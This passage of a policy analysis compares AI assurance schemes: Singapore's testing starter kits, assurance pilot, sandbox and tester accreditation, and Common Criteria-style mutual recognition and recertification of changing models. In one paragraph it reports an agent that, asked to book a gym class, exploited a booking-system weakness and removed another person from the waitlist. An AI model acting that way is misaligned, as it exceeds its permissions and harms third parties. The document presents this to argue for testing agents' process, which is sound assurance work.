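IMDA later produced more specific advice for applications built on language models, such as chatbots. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide based on tests by more than 30 companies and a consultation that drew comments from over 60. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks it covers:

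- hallucination, where the application makes something up
- undesirable content
- disclosure of private or confidential data
- vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards

AI Verify Foundation's open-source tool, Moonshot, can run tests for all four. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains the steps for data disclosure. The user connects the application to Moonshot, selects the test, connects a second model to act as judge, and chooses how many prompts to send. Moonshot then produces a report with a grade from A to E.

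A grade is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. An application that handles 19 of 20 prompts safely would get the same letter as one that handles 475 of 500 safely, although the first score is much less certain. The grade also depends on the judge model, which can miss unsafe answers, as the institutes' joint exercises showed.

In October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, for AI agents. Testers look at which tools an agent used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions, as well as at the final result (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list, but it would have passed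 a test that checked only whether the user got a place.

### The assurance pilot

Much of the first kit came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. The Foundation matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications (deployers) with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and health care. One participant, Changi General Hospital, used AI to help analyse colonoscopies, according to BioSpectrum Asia.

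To be included in the pilot, an application had to be in use or about to be. The tests had to be technical, rather than a review of company policies, and had to cover the whole application, not just the model inside it. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. Twelve applications were for the deployers' own staff and five were for outside users. In 12 cases, a person remained involved in the application's work.

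AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that deployers were most interested in whether the application was accurate and robust, met the rules of its industry, and produced safe content. They found it hard to decide what to test. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part", compared with choosing the tests and interpreting the results.

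Testers rarely used public benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications for outside users. Most wrote test questions for the particular application, and many also tried to break it or simulated unusual cases.

The Foundation also recommends testing the steps inside an application. If a chatbot retrieves the wrong patient's file and summarises it accurately, someone who sees only the answer may blame the model for inventing facts. A test of the search step would reveal the real fault. The Foundation considers such checks essential for agents.

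Most testers relied on human reviewers, judge models or both. The Foundation concluded that people could not review large numbers of answers without help, but that judge models needed careful design and comparison with human grades. It also found that human experts were essential at every stage.

The pilot was a good way to discover practical problems, but it provided little evidence of how safe the applications were. The Foundation published case studies of the methods but no overall count of applications that passed or failed. The pilot also didn't compare testers by having several assess the same application. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for standards that would let two testers reach the same result on the same system. Singapore's later joint test with Korea showed that agent testing was still far from that level of consistency.

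### From pilot to accredited testers

In July 2025 the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent "sandbox", which a deployer can join at any time. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the rules. The deployer and a tester agree on the work, and the tester may charge for it. The Foundation gives advice and makes introductions for free. When it wrote the rules, it was working towards paying part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests carried out in Singapore.

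The results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them with a regulator. They must publish a case study that describes the application, the risks, the tests and the threshold for a good result, but not the result. For example, a case study might include a bank's requirement that its chatbot answer 95% of questions correctly, but not whether the chatbot met it. Regulators can observe unless the company refuses, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

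Participants in the pilot, including Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro, had also asked for testers to be accredited. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Singapore announced a scheme to do this in May 2026, because businesses had no clear definition of a qualified tester. On 14 October the Foundation named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

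AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires a firm to show that it can perform the particular tests it sells, measured against guidance such as the Starter Kit. The firm must also have a good track record, sound finances, enough staff and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of the systems a firm tests, and that a test does not cover later changes to them.

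According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), Ng stressed that accreditation covers specific testing skills, not every kind of AI system. This offers an answer to the British government's worry that assurance services are too varied for one set of requirements. Singapore wrote guidance on a few common tests and then checked whether firms could carry them out, rather than trying to define a good assurance firm in general.

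The scheme is weaker on independence. The published criteria cover competence and finances but do not mention impartiality, which accreditation normally covers. The Foundation accredits testers, but it also writes guidance, maintains the testing software and introduces testers to customers, so it has a reason to want many accredited firms and satisfied customers. UKAS is further removed from the sale of audits, although it has a part in promoting them as a member of the British consortium.

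### What each scheme covers

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who pays | What the public can see | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification (Britain) | An organisation's management of AI | The organisation | The certificate | Several accredited certifiers |
| Planned profession (Britain) | An individual's competence | Not settled | Nothing yet | None yet |
| AI Verify and Moonshot (Singapore) | A system, and the company's processes for it | The company, which uses free tools | Whatever the company publishes | Unclear |
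| Sandbox (Singapore) | An application | The deployer, if the tester charges | A case study without scores | 30 applications in 14 sectors |
| Tester accreditation (Singapore) | A testing firm | No fee | Names of accredited firms | Five firms |

The two countries' plans overlap. Britain's roadmap cites the Singaporean pilot as an example of how to fund assurance research. Enterprise Singapore leads a national programme to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and accredit certifiers for it.

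The developer, the two countries' government AI institutes and outside evaluators are responsible for scoring the safety of M itself, which neither plan is designed to do. If a hospital built a chatbot on M, a Singaporean tester could examine the finished chatbot in the sandbox, while a British certifier could examine how the hospital manages AI. For the hospital's patients, the chatbot test would usually be more informative, as long as the regulator was allowed to see the results.

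Uptake is small in Singapore but easier to count than in Britain. The Edge Singapore reported around the time of the May 2026 announcement that the sandbox had tested 30 applications since February 2025. The pilot accounted for 17 of these, so about 13 joined in the following year. Britain's revenue and jobs figures describe a much larger industry, but they cover many different services and do not show how many AI systems an independent assessor has tested. The number of accredited certifiers also does not show how many companies hold certificates.

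### Can a voluntary market work?

A company that expects a bad result can decide not to hire a tester, so those that volunteer are likely to be the more careful ones, and their experience is weak evidence about the rest. Companies willing to be tested may still not want to pay for it. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) describes assurance as demanding in time, infrastructure and scarce skills, and lists weak market incentives and gaps in regulation among the obstacles to it in developing countries. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a participant in Singapore's pilot, complained that the cost and complexity were too great for organisations without large security budgets or deep knowledge of language models.

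The British government acknowledged in the roadmap that incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak and that some clients would not share the information assessors needed. A map of those needs may help clients who are unsure what to provide, but it does not let assessors compel clients who refuse. Illinois's law, by contrast, will entitle auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

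Supporters reply that customers can create the pressure that the law does not. The trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and buyers are starting to write it into contracts. It gives no figures for how common this is. Such customers may also accept the wrong evidence. For example, an insurer that accepts a 42001 certificate gives M's developer a reason to improve its procedures but little reason to raise the 40%.

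A better argument for voluntary guidance is that it is easier to revise. If Britain made outside testing compulsory before good methods existed, companies would pay for poor tests and might be legally required to keep using them after better ones appeared. Singapore released its kit for agents in October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The international standard Singapore has proposed for testing generative AI could take until 2029 and does not cover agents.

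A compulsory scheme also needs enough qualified people to carry it out. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searches properly and cannot find any, so a larger supply of testers would make the requirement to use them harder to avoid. Britain's professional register and Singapore's accredited firms could supply the testers if either government later required testing. But neither plan sets a date or a condition for deciding this, and if the market stayed too small, either government could use that as a reason to keep delaying.

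The sandbox's confidentiality also has a practical justification, since companies might stay away if a bad score could become public. Singapore could protect them and still publish aggregate results, such as how many applications failed their first test, what kinds of faults testers found and how many of those faults deployers fixed.

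## Mutual recognition of certificates: Common Criteria and accredited laboratories

A Singaporean tester's report on a chatbot, or a British certificate for the company behind it, helps the company abroad only if foreign regulators accept it. Governments already accept one another's security certificates for IT products such as firewalls under an international system called Common Criteria. A much larger recognition system covers ordinary laboratories, such as those that test food or toys, and works through the bodies that accredit them.

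### How Common Criteria works

A firewall vendor first writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions and defines which parts the laboratory will examine. An accredited laboratory then tests the product using a manual common to all countries. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's analysis of how these evaluations fail, reports that they take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

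Some members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) issue certificates and accept those of other members, while the rest only accept them. The CCRA had 36 members in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. In March 2023, 18 members had the right to issue certificates, and the countries that have joined since then only accept them.

Members check each other through peer review. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body handle real evaluations. They normally return every five years. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it saw product evaluation as less and less relevant to cybersecurity, and because few British developers or customers wanted certificates. It still accepts foreign certificates and helps write the requirements.

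Demand for certificates is stronger where governments tie them to purchasing. NIAP, which runs the American scheme, lists certified products that the Defense Department and other agencies can buy for national security systems (NIAP, 2023).

A certificate doesn't guarantee that a product is secure. *sec-certs* (2023) matched a public database of vulnerabilities to certified products and noted that researchers had found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels. Patel adds that a vendor can write the security target so narrowly that the laboratory never examines the features customers use most. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, as developers will under Illinois's AI law.

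### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. They indicate how closely evaluators examined a product, like the levels Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits. At EAL1 evaluators mainly test the product's functions, while at EAL7 the developer must supply formal mathematical evidence about the design. Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4.

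Two firewalls with EAL4 certificates might have met very different requirements, because each vendor wrote its own security target. In response, the members decided to rely more on protection profiles, which set common requirements for a type of product. Governments, vendors and laboratories would write "collaborative" profiles together. According to the Japanese translation of their 2012 plan, the members wanted comparable, reproducible and cost-effective results, with recognition based on a level that every member could achieve.

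CCRA (2012) recorded that every member supported collaborative profiles, but two opposed limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without one. The limit became part of the 2014 agreement. Germany's information security agency, which shares the initials BSI with the British certifier, explains the effect in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. If a certificate includes checks above the limit, other members recognise the certificate only up to the limit. A product evaluated at EAL5 may therefore count as EAL2 abroad.

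atsec (2012), an evaluation laboratory, objected that a product might lack a profile simply because it was new. It also pointed out that governments wanting more than EAL2 for such products could no longer share the cost of evaluation with other members. A year later, atsec (2013) counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, none of which followed the new plan. It thought the deeper problem was that members had not specified what skills laboratories and certification bodies needed, or how to supervise them so that their results would be comparable.

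As a laboratory, atsec had a commercial interest in more demanding evaluations, but its objection about new products is relevant to AI. If governments had an arrangement like this for AI today, almost every model would lack a profile. The members' experience also shows that countries may accept less from each other than each requires at home. European countries with closer ties recognised some higher-level certificates under a separate agreement.

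Countries within the arrangement still differ in practice. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* found that 45.9% of survey participants in 2022 saw a lack of mutual recognition among the countries where their products were sold. The United States listed certified products for two years before archiving them, while other countries listed them for five.

### When a certified product changes

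A certificate applies only to particular versions and configurations of a product. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1. Members therefore agreed on ways to avoid starting certification again when a product changes. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), by the arrangement's development board (CCDB), describes three.

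| What has changed | Process | Who does the main work | Outcome if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product, in a minor way | Maintenance | The developer, whose analysis the certification body reviews | The old certificate covers the new version |
| The product, in a major way | Re-evaluation | A laboratory, reusing earlier results that still apply | A new certificate |
| Only the methods of attack | Re-assessment | The laboratory that did the first evaluation | A longer period of validity, if the holder publishes the report |

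No fixed rule separates minor from major changes. A bug fix can be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. Maintenance generally lasts no more than two years after certification, and it does not include testing the product against new attacks.

If a product does badly in re-assessment, the certificate holder can keep the report private, but the certificate then ceases to be valid. To keep the certificate, the holder must publish the report and disclose the lower level of resistance that the product reached.

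The American scheme, CCEVS, has used maintenance for CertAgent/Dhuma 8.0, software that issues digital identity certificates. Its *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report* refers to the developer's March 2025 analysis of the move from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. By 17 December, CCEVS was reporting on patch level 0.6.

Patches are usually released before the patched version can be certified. Patel explains that a customer must then either install the security fix and leave the certified version, or keep running the certified version with a known flaw. Under an extension to Common Criteria described by ISO/IEC (2023), evaluators examine the original product and the manufacturer's process for making patches, but they don't test the patched product.

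### How accredited laboratories earn trust

Common Criteria laboratories are a small part of a wider system of accredited testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires impartiality, competent staff, suitable equipment and validated methods. Laboratories must also estimate the uncertainty of their measurements where relevant and monitor the quality of their results. Accreditation bodies check laboratories against the standard separately for each kind of test.

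Proficiency testing gives the accreditation body evidence that a laboratory gets the right answer in practice. An organiser sends several laboratories the same item, or samples of the same material, and compares their results. A common score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser has assigned to the item, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score of 3 or more in either direction means that the laboratory should find out what went wrong.

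Suppose several laboratories run the 500-request refusal test on model M, and the organiser assigns a value of 83% with a σ of two percentage points. A laboratory that reports 76% has a z-score of −3.5 and must look for a fault, perhaps in its judge model. With a σ of four points, its z-score would be −1.75 and it would pass. The organiser therefore has to decide, before seeing the results, how much disagreement is tolerable. If the organiser uses the laboratories' average as the assigned value, a fault they all share will not show up.

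Open AI models suit proficiency testing better than blood or paint in one respect, because every laboratory can download an identical copy. Blood samples can differ or spoil. With a closed model, laboratories have to trust the developer to serve them all the same version. The government institutes' joint exercises were informal proficiency tests, but no accreditation depended on them.

Accreditation bodies also send teams to evaluate one another, including by watching them assess laboratories. Those that pass can sign an international recognition arrangement.

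Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over these arrangements this year, combines the work of ILAC and IAF. ILAC covered laboratories, inspectors and organisers of proficiency tests, while IAF covered certifiers of products, people and management systems, according to IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*. The Spanish accreditation body ENAC dates the decision to merge to October 2019 and the legal creation of the new organisation to October 2024. The new organisation admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) reports that it has launched its own recognition arrangement. Existing accreditations and the old ILAC and IAF marks remain valid during the transition, according to Singapore's accreditation body, SAC.

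A laboratory's test of M and a certificate for the management system of M's developer could now both come under one international organisation. But accreditation bodies, not regulators, sign the arrangement, so a health ministry can still refuse a foreign test report unless its own law or a trade agreement requires it to accept one.

### Which conditions AI evaluation meets

| Condition | How Common Criteria meets it | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
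|---|---|---|
| Shared method | A common evaluation manual | Partly met |
| Shared criteria | Protection profiles | Not met |
| Competent laboratories | Accreditation and national supervision | Partly met |
| Peer review | Members examine each other's certification bodies | Not met |
| Stable product | One version in one configuration | Rarely met |
| Trust on national security | Members may refuse certificates for classified uses | Partly met, among allies |

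NIST and the International Network give much of the same advice on evaluation methods, and ISO/IEC has published an overview of AI testing. None of these documents is as detailed as the Common Criteria manual, which divides an evaluation into small steps and requires evaluators to document each one. Korea's and Singapore's results for the same agent differed almost fivefold, which shows how much a manual for agent tests would have to specify. Europe could also end up with its own methods. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that geopolitical tension has reduced cooperation between the European standards bodies and ISO/IEC.

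Shared criteria are further away. China has national pass marks, the EU lets developers set most of their own limits, and no international body has written the equivalent of a protection profile for a chatbot. But countries need shared criteria only to recognise each other's certificates, because a certificate includes a verdict. They can recognise a laboratory's measurements if they agree on how to measure, and each can then apply its own pass mark. AI evaluators could therefore follow the laboratory system before they are ready for a system like Common Criteria.

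They would still need recognised laboratories. Singapore has five accredited AI testers, but the AI Verify Foundation accredited them under its own programme. SAC represents Singapore in the international arrangement, so other countries have no agreement to accept the Foundation's judgement. An accreditation body could assess AI laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing of any kind. Validating the methods would be harder. A laboratory that relied on a judge model as lenient as the one in the institutes' second joint exercise would struggle to show that its refusal test worked.

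Peer review would require more than comparing scores. In the joint exercises, government institutes found and discussed one another's errors, but none could lose its status for poor work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* lists mutual recognition of national AI risk assessments among the Network's purposes. As of early December 2026, the Network appears to have neither a recognition agreement nor a procedure for inspecting its members.

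National security need not prevent all mutual recognition. Common Criteria keeps the laboratory's full technical report confidential and publishes the security target and a shorter certification report. AI evaluators could keep dangerous test questions confidential in a similar way. Members of the arrangement can also refuse to recognise a certificate when a product will handle classified information. Governments could start by recognising each other's tests of privacy or medical advice and leave out tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that would exclude many of the dangers that led them to set up AI institutes.

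Trust is also limited to certain countries. China belongs to neither the CCRA nor the International Network, and the United States has kept most of its framework for testing models before release secret, even from the American public.

### What a crosswalk does and doesn't establish

Governments have so far taken the smaller step of publishing crosswalks, tables that match the items in one country's framework to those in another's. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA completed one between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. In 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute published two between NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the first comparing terms and the second comparing content.

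Crosswalks save companies work. NIST's framework includes evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. If M's developer has already done this, it can use a crosswalk to find where it might be able to use the same documents to answer AI Verify's questions, and then fill the gaps.

However, a match does not show that the two frameworks are equally strict. One country might accept a written policy on security where another requires test results. The same words can also mean different things in different countries. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, notes that "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. A crosswalk also contains no evidence about M, does not assess whoever tested it, and does not commit either government to accept the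 other's findings.

Some supporters of interoperability would reply that frameworks need not be identical. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* compares them to national traffic laws. Countries drive on different sides of the road and set different speed limits, but they can still handle the same shipping containers because they agree on the size. In AI testing, the closest equivalent would be a test report that every regulator could read and trust. A crosswalk helps show what the report should contain, but governments would still have to agree on its format and on who could issue it.

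Mapping standards to one another can lead to a shared standard. Common Criteria grew out of an effort in the 1990s to reconcile American, Canadian and European security criteria. The governments involved went on to write a single standard, agree on a common method and inspect each other's work.

### Countries without assurance providers

Recognition matters most to countries that can't easily test AI themselves. In February 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI published a study of these countries, Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, as well as other research.

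The most visible gaps between countries are in money and computing power. One broad evaluation of 30 language models cost $38,001 in access fees for the closed models, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI, and the United States has 75% of the world's clusters of these chips. India's initial budget for AI trust and safety was about $2 million, while Britain's AI institute received $65 million in 2025.

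Dias also found that many certification bodies lack the funds and staff to add AI to their work, and that skilled assessors often leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries. One interviewee said that mainly companies with international clients paid for assurance, to meet foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Privacy law can add to the cost. For example, an AI research centre in Kenya had to use expensive techniques to test models without moving personal data across borders.

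Few of these countries take part in setting the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Dias counts only one developing country, Kenya, in the International Network.

Bangladesh and Ethiopia can use certificates issued under the CCRA without running a certification scheme of their own. A similar arrangement for AI could let a health ministry without a laboratory see a competent tester's report on M instead of relying on the developer.

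But the ministry would also inherit any gaps in the test. Dias cites a widely used English-language bias test that omits caste, so evaluators in India had to adapt it or write new ones. A certificate based on the original test would be accurate but miss one of the main forms of discrimination in India. Countries that accept certificates but don't issue them would therefore need a say in writing the criteria, as Britain has in the CCRA, and money to test for local problems. Strict requirements for testers could make matters worse if local experts can't afford internationally recognised qualifications.

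### Certificates for models that keep changing

A common objection to AI certificates is that models change too quickly. Suppose M's developer releases a new version every six weeks. Two newer versions would come out during a three-month evaluation, and about eight during the term of a one-year certificate. Ordinary patches have been a problem for Common Criteria, and most commercial models are online services that the developer can change without the customer installing anything.

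The maintenance process would be hard to copy for AI because the developer must show that a change does not affect the tested security functions. Engineers can often show this for conventional software, where a new menu may have no connection to the code that checks passwords. But retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training models to sound warmer made them more error-prone, though a developer might reasonably have classed that training as a minor change.

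Continuous reassessment would replace much of this analysis with new tests. A laboratory could run M's refusal test automatically on every release, at far lower cost than repeating a full audit. But comparing each release only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. If each test used a fresh sample of 500 requests, a drop of less than about five points between two versions could easily be due to chance. M could lose two points at each of eight releases and fall from 83% to 67% without any single drop being large enough to notice. The CCRA's rule that minor changes can add up suggests comparing each release with the version that originally passed.

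Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a decline, and the errors were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in eight releases. The laboratory could repeat any failed test on a larger sample before suspending the certificate. It would also need a supply of new questions to prevent contamination.

If attackers discover a new way around M's safeguards, a version that hasn't changed may become unsafe to use. A scheduled test of releases would miss this, so an AI scheme would also need something like the CCRA's re-assessment.

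Another option is to certify the release process, as ISO/IEC's extension does for patches. The certificate could require M's developer to test every version by an agreed method, withhold any version that scored below 80%, and let an outside laboratory make surprise checks. This would be stronger than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, under which the developer sets its own limits. Users would still rely on the developer's tests between checks.

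Customers can also slow the changes. A hospital could buy access to a fixed version of M and move to a new one only after a laboratory had tested it. Patel wants certified IT products to be able to report whether they are still in the tested configuration. A similar feature would let the hospital confirm that its version, filters and settings matched those in the test report. Whenever the developer fixed a dangerous fault in M, the hospital would face the same choice as the owner of a certified firewall.

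The objection is much weaker against accrediting laboratories, because a laboratory's staff and methods change more slowly than the models it tests, and it can issue a new report for each version. The accreditation body would have to reassess the laboratory when it adopted substantially new methods, such as when it moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. A foreign regulator could then rely on the laboratory's continuing accreditation and a dated result for the version of M that its country's hospitals use.
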